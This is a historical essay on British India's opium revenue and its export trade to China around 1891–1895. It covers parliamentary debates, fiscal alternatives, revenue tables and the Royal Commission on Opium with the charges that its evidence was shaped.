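Lay may have described the meeting accurately, but it took place during a war in which British and French forces were attacking China. Samuel Smith reminded the House that Wade, whom Fergusson had called an authority of the highest importance, took a very different view of such agreements. In 1868 Wade had written that everything China conceded to foreigners had been "extorted against the conscience of the nation".

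Smith was more interested in the promise not to fight. He said that no government had ever made it publicly in Parliament, and he wanted people all over Asia to hear of it the next day. If he was right, the Chinese had little reason to feel free before 1891.

The legal position was also more complicated than Fergusson suggested. Either country could end the 1885 agreement with a year's notice, but Pease pointed out that the earlier treaty would then apply, with an import duty of only 30 taels. Sir Louis Malet, a senior official at the India Office, thought this earlier treaty let China set the likin, its internal tax, as high as it wished. So China could probably have taxed opium out of the market, but its right to ban imports outright rested on what a junior minister had said in a debate.

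China also had a financial reason to accept Indian opium. At 110 taels a chest, the tax on 80,000 chests would have raised about 9 million taels a year. Farquharson said that the Chinese had declined to give up this revenue because they knew how important it was. By 1891 the claim that China accepted Indian opium freely was largely true of its government, but the government's interest in the revenue meant it was not a disinterested judge of what was good for opium smokers.

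### Smuggling and the princely states

Temple's most practical objection was that Pease, who wanted to stop Malwa opium from crossing British territory, could not stop the princes' subjects from growing it. If growers could no longer send their opium to Bombay, they would sell it across the long border with British India. In Bengal, the government would have to pass a new law against a crop that people could grow in their back gardens, and send officials to search for it.

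Earlier experience supported him. The East India Company had failed to suppress the Malwa trade in the 1820s, and according to Richards, the districts bordering the opium states were still the hardest to police. Nearly all Malwa opium went abroad, and even a small part of it would have swamped the licensed shops if it had been sold in India.

The Government of India had stopped poppy growing across most of its territory. It banned the crop in the Bombay Presidency in 1853 and in Assam in 1860. In the Central Provinces it cut the number of licensed growers from 7,085 in the mid-1860s to 2,406 in 1878, and then ended legal cultivation. James Lyall, a retired governor of the Punjab who defended the government on the Royal Commission, took pride in this record. He pressed the secretary of the Anti-Opium Society to admit that British policy had ended poppy growing in most of British India and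 much of the princely states.

These bans worked partly because people could still buy opium legally from a licensed shop. They show that the government could control where the poppy grew, though not that it could have stopped Indians from using the drug. The government could also bargain with the princes. Fergusson himself mentioned states that had agreed by treaty to suppress the crop in return for duty-free Malwa opium for their own use. Doing the same in Malwa would have meant compensating princes who lived well off the trade, which would have been expensive but not obviously impossible.

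### The fear of unrest

In 1857 Indian soldiers mutinied and much of northern India rose against the British. Richards describes how badly this shook the government, which was reluctant to interfere with Indian customs for decades afterwards. He leaves open whether the government's fear was reasonable or paranoid. In November 1893 Lyall noted in his diary that Sir Charles Crosthwaite, a senior official, saw a dangerous growth of hostility to British rule. Crosthwaite blamed it partly on too much government and too many innovations, and partly on abuse from the press and the Congress.

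Opium was part of ordinary life in many places. Among the Rajputs of western India, hosts offered guests opium dissolved in water, and enemies drank it together when they made peace. Mothers in the north and west gave tiny doses to babies to keep them quiet and protect them from fever and diarrhoea. Fergusson said that taking the drug away from people with such settled habits would require force "amounting to downright tyranny".

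Samuel Smith proposed that the government let the people of each town vote on whether to keep their opium shops, and he did not believe a single town would keep them. He was probably far too confident, but a local vote would have answered the charge of tyranny.

In practice the government did interfere when it had enough reason, as with Lansdowne's order on opium shops and the rules for Burma. Taxes had also been changing customs. The Rajput ceremonies were dying out, partly because opium had become so expensive.

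The fear of interfering with Indian habits had little to do with the trade to China. If the government had stopped exporting opium, no Indian would have had to give up a daily pill. The people who stood to lose were the growers, the merchants and the princes. Fergusson argued separately that the government could not suddenly take away a living that people had earned lawfully for years. This was a good reason to end the trade slowly and pay compensation, but a weaker reason to continue it indefinitely, since growers in some districts were already leaving poppy for other crops.

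### Indian taxpayers and Indian opinion

Fergusson asked how India could replace the money. Officials found it very hard to think of a new tax that would not hurt people, and members of the House were already asking them to reduce the tax on salt, which even the poorest had to buy. If India gave up opium, he said, it would have to put off that cut indefinitely. Temple added that the revenue helped to pay for famine relief. Nearly all the opium revenue came from smokers abroad, so any Indian tax that replaced it would fall on people who had been paying almost none of it.

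Farquharson said that India would go bankrupt, but Fergusson called this "an extravagant statement". Fergusson also told the House that India's revenue had grown by £7 million in the past five years, which was more than opium brought in after costs. Much of that increase had gone on new spending, but the growth suggests that India could have replaced the opium money over time. The campaigners also argued that Britain should pay, but the British government refused to promise this.

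Many educated Indians, including most Congress leaders, took the government's side. Richards describes the press as strongly against prohibition, and the Madras *Hindu*'s fear of national bankruptcy was typical. T. N. Mukherji, an Indian official who had visited Britain to help organise exhibitions, called opium "the poor man's solace" and said that people suspected the campaigners of wanting to sell India more whisky and rum. In 1890 he had suggested that the English give up drink and take opium instead, arguing that this would make their families happier and help India pay its yearly charges to Britain.

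Haridas Veharidas, a former chief minister of the princely state of Junagarh, thought it unfair of British reformers to attack opium before they had done anything about alcohol, which both Hindus and Muslims had religious reasons to reject. Anyone could import and sell European spirits in India without a licence.

Sir Antony MacDonnell, the acting governor of Bengal, told the Viceroy in 1893 that he could name several prominent Bengalis who condemned the agitation against opium. They would not oppose it openly, because the radical members of Parliament who attacked opium also supported the Congress. Indian opposition to abolition may therefore have been wider than it appeared in public.

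Some Indians opposed the trade. Pease presented a petition from 4,100 inhabitants of India on the day of the debate, and members of the Brahmo Samaj, a Hindu reform movement, later helped the campaigners find witnesses. Most of the Indians whose views survive were landowners, professional men, merchants or officials. Their opinions show that abolition was not a popular cause among Indian political leaders, but they are much weaker evidence of what labourers, poppy growers or the families of heavy users thought.

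### What the arguments were worth without the revenue

Glen's research on the years from 1857 to 1906 suggests that officials had mixed motives for defending the trade, not just greed. He finds that no single aim drove opium policy. Different levels of government followed different ideas, and both local politics and resistance from colonial subjects changed their decisions. Many of those involved could neither condone opium nor condemn it. Fergusson, for example, defended the revenue while admitting that it was "objectionable in many ways".

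Some of the officials' arguments would have made sense even if opium had earned nothing. The risk of smuggling and the anger a ban might cause were real reasons not to ban the drug inside India. The comparison with alcohol was a reason to let adults buy opium, but not for a government to lend money to growers and run factories.

The arguments about China, by contrast, only answered objections to the trade. If the Chinese would have smoked just as much without Indian opium, and their government was free to refuse it, then Britain was doing less harm than Pease thought, but that was not a reason to go on selling. A government that made no money from the trade could have left it to others.

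Bengal opium was also the part of the trade that the Government of India could most easily have phased out. It decided each year how much land to license for poppy, and ministers boasted that they were already reducing the area. Fergusson claimed that Bengal had a million fewer acres under poppy than ten years before. He must have been mistaken, because the two agencies had only about 562,000 acres in 1879-80, but W. H. Smith's figure of a one-fifth reduction in five years is believable. The government could have kept cutting until the exports stopped, without closing any opium shops in India. Apart from the growers' loss of a cash crop, the main reason not to do so was the Indian budget's loss of revenue.

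## How far the government depended on the money

The amount of revenue India would have lost by giving up opium depends on the year and the method of counting. Gross opium revenue was everything the government took at the auctions and in pass fees. Net opium revenue was what remained after it paid the growers and ran the factories, and was the amount it would have had to replace. India's total revenue can also be counted in two ways. The gross total included money from railways, canals and the post office, while the net total excluded these and deducted the cost of collecting taxes.

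### A falling share

Richards puts opium revenue in the 1880s at 93.5 million rupees a year, or 16% of the government's total revenue. The 93.5 million must be gross, since net opium revenue in the very good year of 1880-81 was only 84.5 million. His percentage implies a total revenue of about 584 million rupees. According to the Imperial Gazetteer of India, the government's official handbook, gross revenue was about that size in 1876-77 but had passed 700 million by 1882-83, which would make opium's share about 13%. Richards may have left some receipts out of his total, but 16% looks rather high for the decade as a whole.

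*The Economic Importance of Indian Opium and Trade with China* (Deming, 2011), a college working paper, gives opium's average share of government revenue as 15% between 1842 and 1880. The Government of India's annual accounts for 1906-07 (1908) cover the end of the period.

| Period | Gross opium revenue (million rupees) | Net opium revenue (million rupees) | Opium's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
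| 1842–1880, average | – | – | 15% of total revenue | Deming |
| 1876-77 | – | about 62 | 16% of net revenue | Imperial Gazetteer of India |
| 1880-81 | – | 84.5 | – | Pease, in the Commons |
| 1880s, yearly average | 93.5 | – | 16% of total revenue, or about 13% of the 1882-83 total | Richards |
| 1891, estimate | – | 53 | – | Pease, in the Commons |
| 1902-03 | – | about 43 | 7% of net revenue | Imperial Gazetteer of India |
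| 1906-07 | 84.9 | 56.2 | 7.5% of total revenue | Government of India |

The net sums for 1876-77 and 1902-03 are approximate because they come from applying the Gazetteer's percentages to its totals for net revenue, about 390 million and 610 million rupees. The older figures are also inexact because the opium records have a margin of error, which Richards put at 10 to 20%.

Opium revenue began to fall while exports were still high. China imported 40,200 chests in 1838-39, according to Glen. Richard Newman, in *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14* (1989), gives an average export of 82,827 chests a year in the 1870s, with a peak of 94,835 in 1879-80. Average exports were higher still in the 1880s, yet by 1891 net revenue was more than a third below its 1880-81 level. India was earning less on the opium it sold because Chinese growers were competing for its customers. After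 1895 the Indian crops were also poor, and the government had to pay its growers more.

Opium revenue was hard to budget for. A good harvest lowered that year's net revenue, because the government paid the growers at once but could not sell the opium until the following year. The Imperial Gazetteer of India lists a fall in opium receipts as one of the four special dangers to Indian finance, along with war, famine and a falling rupee.

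For most of the nineteenth century opium was the government's second-largest source of revenue after the land tax, as Bauer notes. It lost that place around 1890. Salt brought in 68 million rupees net in 1888-89 and 84 million in 1902-03, when it raised about twice as much as opium. By 1906-07 the excise on drink and drugs inside India also brought in slightly more than opium exports, before costs.

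### Why it was hard to give up

Officials valued opium revenue partly because it seemed cheap to collect. Deming cites a comparison by the historian J. Y. Wong for 1858-59, in which collection cost 1.84% of gross receipts for opium, 10.52% for land and 11.83% for salt. Over ten years, collecting the pass fees on Malwa opium never cost more than 0.6% of what they brought in.

The comparison is too favourable to Bengal opium, which the government had to buy and manufacture before it could sell. In the accounts for 1906-07, opium charges were about £1.91 million, or 34% of the £5.66 million in receipts. Collecting the salt revenue cost 8% of receipts that year, and collecting the income tax cost less than 2%. So the Bengal monopoly was a highly profitable manufacturing business, unlike the Malwa fee, which was a tax that cost little to collect.

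A stronger reason was that hardly anyone who paid for the revenue could make trouble for the government over it. Smokers in China paid most of it in the price of their opium. If Bauer is right, the growers paid some of it by selling their crop for less than it cost to grow, but this did not appear in the accounts as a tax. An income tax, by contrast, fell on merchants, lawyers and officials in India's large towns, who could complain through newspapers and associations.

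The central government also kept all the opium money. It shared land revenue, stamps and excise with the provinces, but the Imperial Gazetteer of India lists opium as "wholly Imperial", like salt and customs. The central government spent more than three times as much as all the provinces together. If its revenue was in the same proportion, opium's 7.5% of total revenue in 1906-07 was about 10% of the central government's revenue. A Viceroy who gave up opium would have had to cover the loss from his own budget or take the money from the provinces.

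Opium exports also helped India make its yearly payments in London for interest on debt, railway capital, stores, and the pensions and leave pay of British officials. These payments, known as the Home charges, came to about £17.7 million in 1902-03. To meet them, the Secretary of State sold bills in London that the Indian treasury would cash in rupees raised from Indian taxpayers. Merchants bought the bills because they needed rupees to pay for Indian exports, including opium, and the Secretary of State used their pounds to pay the Home charges.

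Paying the Home charges by selling bills for rupees worked only while India exported more than it imported, and in the middle of the century opium contributed more to the export surplus than any other product. Without it, fewer merchants would have wanted rupees, and the Secretary of State would probably have had to sell his bills for less. Giving up opium therefore threatened to raise the cost of the Home charges while reducing the revenue for paying them. The danger shrank as other exports grew. Excluding bullion, India exported goods worth 610 million rupees in 1876-77 and 1,290 million in 1902-03.

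### The fall of silver

The rupee was a silver coin, and from the early 1870s silver lost value against gold. A rupee bought about 23 pence in 1872-73 but only about 13 pence in 1894-95. India's debts in London were in pounds, so as the rupee fell, the government had to raise more rupees to pay the same bill.

The Imperial Gazetteer of India calculates the exchange loss for 1894-95, the worst year. India paid 289 million rupees to cash bills worth £15.8 million in London. At the 1872-73 exchange rate, it would have paid 166 million. The difference of 123 million rupees was more than twice the net opium revenue that Pease had quoted in 1891.

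The government survived a loss larger than its entire opium revenue, so it could presumably have survived without opium too. But it had to cover that loss while campaigners were asking it to give up the opium revenue as well, and it had already used up the most obvious new taxes.

In 1886 the government introduced an income tax. In 1888 it raised the salt duty by a quarter and put a duty on imported petroleum. The three measures together brought in more than 20 million rupees a year. In 1894 it restored a general duty on imports, which raised about another 30 million. In eight years the government had found new revenue roughly equal to what it was earning from opium, and spent it on exchange losses, the army and the conquest of Upper Burma.

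In 1893 the government stopped minting silver freely for the public, and by 1899-1900 the rupee had settled at 16 pence. With the exchange rate stable, the budget showed large surpluses, so the government could do without opium revenue much more easily in 1905 than in 1893.

### What else the government could tax

The land tax was by far the largest source of revenue, providing 44% of the net total in 1876-77 and 39% in 1902-03. But the government had fixed it permanently in most of Bengal in the 1790s, so landholders there owed the same sum however much their rents rose. Parts of Madras, Assam and the United Provinces (west of Bihar) had the same arrangement. Elsewhere officials could revise the tax, usually every twenty or thirty years.

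The permanent settlement covered much of the region where the government bought its opium. Under the settlement, the government could not raise the land tax in Bihar, but it could set the price it paid for opium there and sell the drug for several times as much.

Even in the rest of India the land tax grew slowly. Leaving out Upper Burma, which the British annexed in 1886, it rose by about 1.6 million rupees a year over 25 years. At that rate, the increase would have taken 35 years to match the net opium revenue of 1906-07. Collections also fell sharply in droughts, when the government most needed money for famine relief.

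The salt duty was the easiest tax to increase, because the government already had the staff to collect it. But it took a larger share of a labourer's income than of a landowner's, because both needed about the same amount of salt. The government treated the duty as a reserve, cutting it in 1882, when its finances were healthy, and raising it again in 1888. Sales fell in years of scarcity, which suggests that poor families were already going without.

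Customs duties could have brought in more money, but British manufacturers made them hard to raise. In 1878 and 1879 the government removed the duty on coarse cotton cloth because the duty protected Indian mills against English ones. In 1882 it abolished the general import duties, although it had just fought an expensive war in Afghanistan. When it restored them in 1894, it left out cotton goods. Nine months later it needed the money and taxed cotton goods too, but it put an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills so that English cloth would not be at a disadvantage.

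The 30 million rupees that these duties raised would have covered more than half of the opium revenue of 1891. India went without this income for twelve years, largely for the benefit of British trade. British policy had therefore partly created the shortage that ministers described in 1891, when they told the Commons that India had nothing else to tax.

The income tax was new and small. An earlier one had ended in 1873, and the one introduced in 1886 applied to incomes above 500 rupees a year but not to income from farming, so it missed most of the wealth in the country. A landlord in Bengal paid a fixed land tax but no income tax on his rents. In 1903 the government also exempted everyone earning less than 1,000 rupees. Ending the exemption for landowners might have raised a good deal, but landowners were among the strongest supporters of British rule.

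### Replacing opium in 1906-07

According to the accounts for 1906-07, opium brought in £5,660,528 and cost about £1,913,000. To replace the net revenue, new taxes would have had to raise about £3,747,000, or 56.2 million rupees at the official rate of 15 rupees to the pound.

The salt duty in most of India was then 1.5 rupees a maund, a measure of about 82 pounds, and salt brought in 65.4 million rupees. To raise another 56.2 million, the government would have had to increase the duty by 86%, to about 2.8 rupees, if people had kept buying as much salt. If sales had dropped to their 1902-03 level, when the duty was 2.5 rupees, it would have had to charge nearly 3.5 rupees.

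The income tax brought in only 21.4 million rupees. It would have had to raise more than three and a half times as much from the same taxpayers to replace the opium revenue on its own.

Combining the surplus with higher taxes looks more manageable. The surplus in 1906-07 was about £1.59 million, or 24 million rupees. Putting the salt duty back to 2 rupees, no more than most people had paid in 1903, would have added about 22 million, and increasing the income tax by half would have added about 11 million. Together these would have covered the loss of all the opium revenue that year. But one bad monsoon could wipe out a surplus, so a careful finance minister would not have relied on this plan for ever.

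Between 1903 and 1905 the government cut the salt duty from 2.5 rupees to 1.5. This cost it 34 million rupees a year at the 1902-03 level of salt sales, or 44 million at the higher level of 1906-07. The loss was similar to the net revenue from opium, which was about 43 million rupees in 1902-03. Officials chose to relieve Indian salt buyers rather than give up opium. Many Indians would have made the same choice, but the government could by then have found the money to replace the opium revenue.

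### Whether opium made the empire possible

Carl Trocki, in *Opium, Empire and the Global Political Economy* (1999), argues that opium made the British empire in Asia possible, and Hans Derks takes a similar view. Marc Jason Gilbert, whom Deming cites, calls the revenue indispensable. The economic historians Leigh Gardner and Tirthankar Roy instead treat the revenue as useful but replaceable.

*Opium in India*, a polemic by Jungkow, an economics student, argues against the claim that Britain turned India into an "opium economy". It puts opium below 9% of revenue from 1792 to 1856 and below 12% from 1857 to 1920. In 1900, poppy covered about 500,000 of Bengal's 53 million acres under crops, or just under 1%.

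The land figures refute the idea of an opium economy, but they show little about the budget. The government's income was small compared with India's total output, so a crop on 1% of the fields could provide a large part of that income. Jungkow's revenue figures are averages over very long periods. The first period begins when the China trade was still small, and the second ends seven years after the government had stopped selling opium for China. Deming's 15% and Jungkow's 12% come from the same tables, which Richards published in another article in 2002. They differ mainly because Deming chose the decades when the trade was at its height.

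Deming and Jungkow disagree more seriously about exports. Deming says opium made up 31.5% of India's exports between 1842 and 1859, while Jungkow says it never exceeded 22% after 1811. Deming's figure for 1859 to 1880, 18.66%, is within Jungkow's limit.

Wong argues that opium revenue was indispensable by comparing it with the interest on the government's debt. According to Deming, Wong found that the revenue only covered the interest before the Second Opium War but was two to three times as large afterwards. Figures in the Imperial Gazetteer of India give a smaller margin. In 1876-77 the government paid about 45 million rupees in net interest on its ordinary debt, which excluded borrowing for railways and canals. Net opium revenue was about 62 million, or 1.4 times as much, which was still enough to reassure the government's lenders.

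The government's surplus is a better test of how far it depended on opium. Between 1876 and 1903 its ordinary revenue exceeded its ordinary spending by 910 million rupees, or about 34 million a year. Every figure for net opium revenue in these years is higher than this average. Without opium, and with no other changes, the government would have had no surplus. It spent the surplus on famine relief (the most, at about 263 million rupees), military campaigns (222 million), frontier and harbour defences, and new railways.

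The government could have made other changes to offset the loss of opium revenue. The net cost of the army rose from an average of 174 million rupees a year in the late 1870s to 276 million in the years after 1902, an increase almost twice the net opium revenue of 1906-07. Total net revenue also grew by more than half between 1876 and 1903, while opium revenue was falling, and new taxes accounted for only a small part of the growth.

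Trocki's claim is therefore most plausible for the decades before about 1860, when the East India Company was borrowing to pay for its wars, India had fewer other exports, and opium paid for much of the tea that Britain bought from China. Even for those decades, the figures show only that the empire would have been poorer and perhaps smaller without opium. By the 1890s the government could have replaced the money at a heavy cost to Indian taxpayers or to the army, and by 1905 the cost would have been moderate.

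### The other governments that lived on opium

While opium was illegal in China, silver left the country to pay for it. Glen describes how this hurt peasants, who had to pay their taxes in silver as it became scarcer. After legalization, the Qing government came to rely on its own taxes on opium imports. In 1896, duty and likin on foreign opium made up 19.82% of China's customs revenue, according to *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14*. This is higher than any of the figures for opium's share of India's revenue in the table above, although customs were only part of the Qing government's income.

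Chinese officials also taxed opium grown in China, but at lower rates than imports to help it compete. Much of this money stayed in the provinces. A governor who suppressed poppy growing would lose revenue and anger farmers, and in poor provinces such as Yunnan he had few other products to tax. China's offer to give up its own crop would therefore be costly to carry out, and some British officials doubted, with some reason, that it could keep the promise.

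The smaller British colonies in Asia depended on opium even more. The Straits Settlements leased the right to prepare and sell smoking opium to syndicates of Chinese merchants, whose rent often made up around half of the government's revenue. Hong Kong sold a similar monopoly, once held by Lo-aqui, whom Glen describes as a pirate and gangster. Chinese residents there also used opium as money. Singapore and Hong Kong were free ports that depended on attracting ships, so neither colony could easily replace opium revenue with customs duties like those India had restored in 1894.

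## Whether the money shaped the evidence: the Royal Commission of 1893 to 1895

Most of what Parliament knew about opium in India came from the officials who made and sold it. When the Commons debated the trade on 30 June 1893, Alfred Webb, an Irish Quaker, warned members not to rely on them. He said that people who ran a system had always combined to defend it, and gave American slavery as an example. The Prime Minister, William Gladstone, agreed. According to Hansard, he said that prejudice sometimes made those best placed to understand a question "know the least and worst". He was thinking of slavery in the West Indies, where his father had owned plantations.

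Both men wanted a royal commission, a panel that the Crown appoints to take evidence and report. They disagreed about what it should ask.

### The two motions

| | Webb's motion | Gladstone's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The House called the revenue morally indefensible in 1891 | Many people object to the revenue on moral grounds |
| Main question | How India can do without the money | Whether to prohibit opium except for medicine |
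| Finance | Savings in army and civil spending, development of India's resources, temporary help from the British Exchequer | Compensation, the cost of enforcing a ban, the loss of revenue |
| The people of India | They ought not to bear the cost | Are they willing to bear all or part of it? |
| Harm | No question | Effects of opium on people in India |
| China | No question | No question |

Gladstone gave fair reasons for rejecting Webb's version. The House had never finished voting in 1891, and he would not promise to end the trade until he knew it could be done. The phrase "temporary assistance" might mean a loan or a gift, and he thought members should know which before they offered it.

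On 10 July 1893, Sir William Wedderburn asked whether the commission could look for savings that would balance India's budget without opium. Gladstone replied, according to Hansard, that spending was outside its scope and that one commission could not do both jobs. The commission therefore had to add up everything India would lose by ending the trade, but could not look for ways to make up the loss. By 1895 the government had appointed a second commission to look into India's military spending, too late to affect the first one's conclusions.

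Webb had not asked about China because he thought the House had already condemned that part of the trade. The omission worked against him when members rejected his motion and carried Gladstone's by 184 votes to 105. The inquiry would therefore assess the opium revenue but not the drug's effects on Chinese users, whose purchases supplied most of that revenue.

Joseph Pease read out the names of sixteen members of the government who had voted with him in 1891 and asked how they could now refer a moral question to a commission. One of them was Henry Fowler, who was Secretary of State for India when the commission reported.

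The British government at first intended India to pay for the inquiry. According to Hansard, Gladstone told the Commons in July 1893 that this was the usual practice, and a member called it an improper use of Indian revenue. By December, Hansard records, the Indian and British treasuries were sharing the cost.

### The nine members

Lord Brassey, who chaired the commission, was a former Liberal member of Parliament who wrote about navies and knew little of India. The Secretary of State, Lord Kimberley, told the Viceroy that Brassey was "perhaps not a very strong man" but hard-working and impartial. James Lyall and Arthur Fanshawe came from the Indian administration and favoured keeping the trade. Fanshawe ran the Indian post office and had earlier worked on excise revenue.

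Henry Wilson, a radical Liberal member of Parliament, and Joseph Pease's brother Arthur, who sat on the Anti-Opium Society's council, were on the other side. Richards counts Robert Mowbray, a Conservative member, as uncommitted, though Mowbray had voted against Pease's motion in 1891. Sir William Roberts, the physician, had never expressed an opinion on opium, as far as a colleague knew.

The Viceroy nominated the Commission's two Indian members. Sir Antony MacDonnell recommended one of them, the Maharaja of Darbhanga, a major landowner in Bihar who gave generously to the Indian National Congress. MacDonnell wrote that the Maharaja wanted to keep the opium revenue and could be "of great help to us". The Maharaja missed most of the hearings because of heart disease. Richards thinks the Viceroy chose the other member, Haridas Veharidas, to speak for the princely states that exported Malwa opium.

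The government thus had two of its own men on the Commission and had picked two more with interests close to its own. Yet after the early hearings, the Anti-Opium Society's journal called the Commission as fair-minded a tribunal as it could have wanted. The campaigners' later complaints about how officials collected the evidence deserve more attention than their complaints about the members.

### Seventy days of hearings

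The Commission sat in London for six days in September 1893 and began work in Calcutta on 18 November. Four members sailed to Burma for hearings in Rangoon and Mandalay. In January the whole party took a special train through Patna, Benares and Lucknow to Lahore, then turned south and finished in Bombay on 22 February 1894. The Commission held public hearings on 70 of its 83 days in India.

The Commission's 723 witnesses answered more than 28,000 questions, and the record fills seven volumes. The Anti-Opium Society brought forward 152 of the witnesses, just over a fifth. Another 133 were civil officials or army officers, and 87 were rulers or officials of Indian states. Of the 161 doctors who testified, 81 worked for the government. The Commission advertised for witnesses but got little response, and it sought out the leaders of Indian society. It heard few ordinary growers or labourers and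 hardly any women.

It also sent written questions to people in China, Hong Kong and the Straits Settlements. Some of the replies estimated how many opium smokers suffered at least some injury. Pease read out a summary in 1895, which Hansard reports:

| Who replied | Share of smokers injured |
|---|---|
| Medical missionaries | 71% |
| Other missionaries | 74% |
| British consuls | 58% |
| Government doctors | 55% |
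| Other doctors | 61% |
| Other officials | 40% |
| One merchant | 80% |
| The Sassoons, a firm that imported opium | 10% |

None of these people had counted smokers, and "injury" could mean almost anything. But the consuls, who served the British government and had no missions to defend, still thought that more than half of smokers came to some harm. The Commission printed the replies and made no proposal about China, arguing that the Chinese would grow their own opium if India stopped exporting it.

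### What the Commission found

Eight of the nine members signed the final report in April 1895. They concluded that opium did not cause "extensive moral or physical degradation" in India, and that the campaigners had exaggerated the harm. Roberts's medical study provided much of the support for these conclusions. He found that the drug rarely if ever caused insanity. He answered the charge that it encouraged suicide by saying that Assam, which consumed the most opium, had the fewest suicides.

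The Commission's members rejected a ban on non-medical opium because they could not see how anyone would enforce it. British India had more than 220 million people and only 1,800 hospitals and dispensaries under European supervision. Most people who took opium for a cough or a fever never saw a trained doctor, so nobody could clearly separate medical use from habitual use.

The commissioners were harder on smoking, and recommended that every province stop licensing shops to prepare and sell opium for the pipe. The two Indian members went further. Veharidas wanted a law against smoking opium in any form, and the Maharaja agreed and also wanted the drug sold in bottles marked "poison". The Commission condemned smoking in India, where few people smoked and little money depended on it, but left alone the exports that supplied millions of smokers abroad. This was partly because its instructions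 covered consumption in India and not in China.

On finance, the members concluded that India could not afford the lost revenue, the compensation and the cost of policing a ban. Fowler later told the Commons that opium supplied on average 27% of the princely states' revenue, a larger share than it did for the Government of India. He also said that guarding the land frontier against smuggled Malwa opium would mean watching at least 5,000 miles, and that an older customs line half as long had needed 12,000 officers and men.

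The members reported "unanimous" testimony that Indians would not be willing to pay for prohibition. The testimony was not unanimous, because Bishop Thoburn, the Methodist missionary, had told them in Calcutta that Indians overwhelmingly favoured prohibition despite the cost, though he may well have been wrong. Willingness to pay was also a poor test of what Indians thought about opium. Webb had proposed to spare them the cost, and people may refuse to pay more tax for a reform without opposing the reform itself.

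### Opium as a protection against malaria

Malaria was one of the most common diseases in India, and many Indians believed that opium eased its fevers and helped prevent them. If they were right, a ban on opium would lead to deaths.

Roberts examined the claim in some detail. In the 1850s, army and civil doctors of the Indian Medical Service had tested anarcotine, one of the active substances in opium, on patients with recurring fevers. They reported that a large enough dose stopped the attacks as well as quinine did. Patna opium contained about 6.4% anarcotine, so a patient had to swallow about 16 grains of opium to get one grain of anarcotine, and that much opium could poison anyone who was not already a heavy user.

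The lightest users in Roberts's figures got at most about a third of a grain of anarcotine a day. He still thought moderate users probably had some protection, though his calculations gave little reason to expect it.

Doctors who gave evidence were sharply divided. J. R. Wallace, who had practised in Calcutta for fourteen years, said he had given opium a fair trial against malaria for ten or twelve months. He said it relieved aches but did not prevent or shorten the attacks, and he thought it could harm patients whose livers malaria had already damaged. A lecturer with thirty years in government service called the idea that opium prevented malaria "a new theory" that he had never met as a student or practitioner. Webb had pointed out in 1893 that opium use in India and China was highest in districts with little malaria, although a comparison between districts cannot show whether the drug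 helped the people who took it.

In 1897 Ronald Ross, an army doctor in India, found the malaria parasite in mosquitoes, and prevention came to mean draining water, using nets and taking quinine. Anarcotine, now called noscapine, is still used as a cough medicine. The anthropologist Paul Winther, in *Anglo-European Science and the Rhetoric of Empire* (2005), argues that the malaria claim gave the opium trade a scientific justification when its defenders needed one. Roberts does not seem to have acted in bad faith. He cited old trials that his colleagues had published and explained why the doses were dangerous. But he gave a weak claim the benefit of the doubt, which helped the case for keeping the opium revenue.

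### The charge of whitewash

Before his own appointment, Lyall wrote to the Viceroy, Lord Lansdowne, about the inquiry's purpose. He thought the facts were already well known, and the aim was apparently to collect opinions, above all Indian ones, "which will carry sufficient weight to enable the question to be shelved". Richards also describes how ministers in London, the Viceroy's council and retired officials coordinated their response because they saw the inquiry as a serious threat to the government's finances and security.

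In September 1893 Lyall urged Lansdowne to have local officials explain the question to Indian gentlemen with impressive names and get them to volunteer as witnesses. Lansdowne replied that he had sent an officer round the provinces, but that they must avoid anything that looked like "tutoring the witnesses". The government also lent the Commission its secretaries and another official, R. M. Dane, who took charge of the evidence.

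Pease attacked all this in the Commons on 24 May 1895, when he again asked members to call the revenue morally indefensible. John Ellis, who seconded him, had gone through the volumes for examples. An Indian doctor named Roy sent in evidence against the existing system at an officer's request. The officer then wrote that, on government instructions, Roy need not appear. Roy appeared anyway and told the Commission that others had been treated the same way. At Lucknow, 23 of the 24 witnesses who appeared supported the government. Ellis said the list of people not called included two government officers who were ready to testify that ending cultivation would hurt neither revenue nor rents.

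His worst example came from Rajputana, a group of princely states in the west. The government's agent there appointed a Colonel Abbott to find witnesses. Abbott sent out several pages of leading questions, then gathered his witnesses a week early and interviewed them all. When he reported back, another official replied that the loss of revenue was not clear enough and told him to take further steps. Meanwhile, police in the district of Gya, in Bihar, were asking villagers whom Henry Wilson had met and what he had said. The local revenue collector admitted to the Commission that he had spoken to the police superintendent about it.

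Wilson refused to sign the report and wrote a separate dissent, with a memorandum on the conduct of the authorities in India. Fowler called it a very serious censure of the Government of India. In January 1895 Brassey had told Wilson that long discussion would not be useful and that the Commission's work must end within weeks. The other members later regretted in their report that Wilson had not shared his views with them.

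Other critics re-examined the printed evidence. Joshua Rowntree, a Quaker and former member of Parliament, did so for the campaigners in *The Opium Habit in the East* (1895). In 1899 Arnold Foster, a missionary in China, compared the report with the replies from China. Several historians have since agreed with them. Richards quotes David Owen's 1934 history, which accused the Commission of "rubberstamping" the existing system. Richards also quotes Virginia Berridge and Griffith Edwards, who wrote in 1981 that people had long regarded the report as a whitewash.

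### The defence

Fowler, who replied in the Commons, had voted in 1891 to call the revenue morally indefensible and was now the minister responsible for it. He admitted that he had not read the evidence and agreed with much of what Ellis had said about some of the cases. But he pointed out that the Commission had investigated the charges of unfairness and cleared the government of them all, and that its report had not yet had time to reach India. He said he was not arguing about whether the sale of opium was morally defensible. His objections were the lost revenue, the princes and the danger of interfering with people's habits.

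Mowbray, who had sat through the hearings, gave the better answer, which was that the Commission had never turned away a witness put forward by the Anti-Opium Society, though it ran out of time for many on the other side. Five witnesses came from a single Lucknow association that had 175 members in a city of more than 273,000 people. Mowbray had expected the case against opium to grow stronger in India, but he concluded that there was no case against it from a national point of view.

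Richards makes the fullest case for the Commission. He accepts that the government tried to influence the result, but thinks the members followed Parliament's instructions and reported accurately what witnesses told them. Most officials had few doubts about opium and needed no coaching, and the government easily found Indian witnesses who agreed with it. He considers the reformers more prejudiced than the officials, because the reformers condemned an Indian habit without asking what Indians valued in it.

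This is persuasive about adults who swallowed opium in small amounts, but less so about other parts of the report, such as its claims about infants. Roberts argued that so many Indian mothers would not have gone on giving opium to their babies if it did much harm. He relied partly on Dr Hendley of Jaipur, who had looked at 100 children brought for vaccination and found the 78 who took opium as healthy as the rest. Hendley also gave the Commission a summary of replies from 55 people in Jaipur, which Pease read to the House. The summary described the custom as the principal cause of infant deaths there. The vaccination figures could not refute this, because they too left out anyone the drug had killed.

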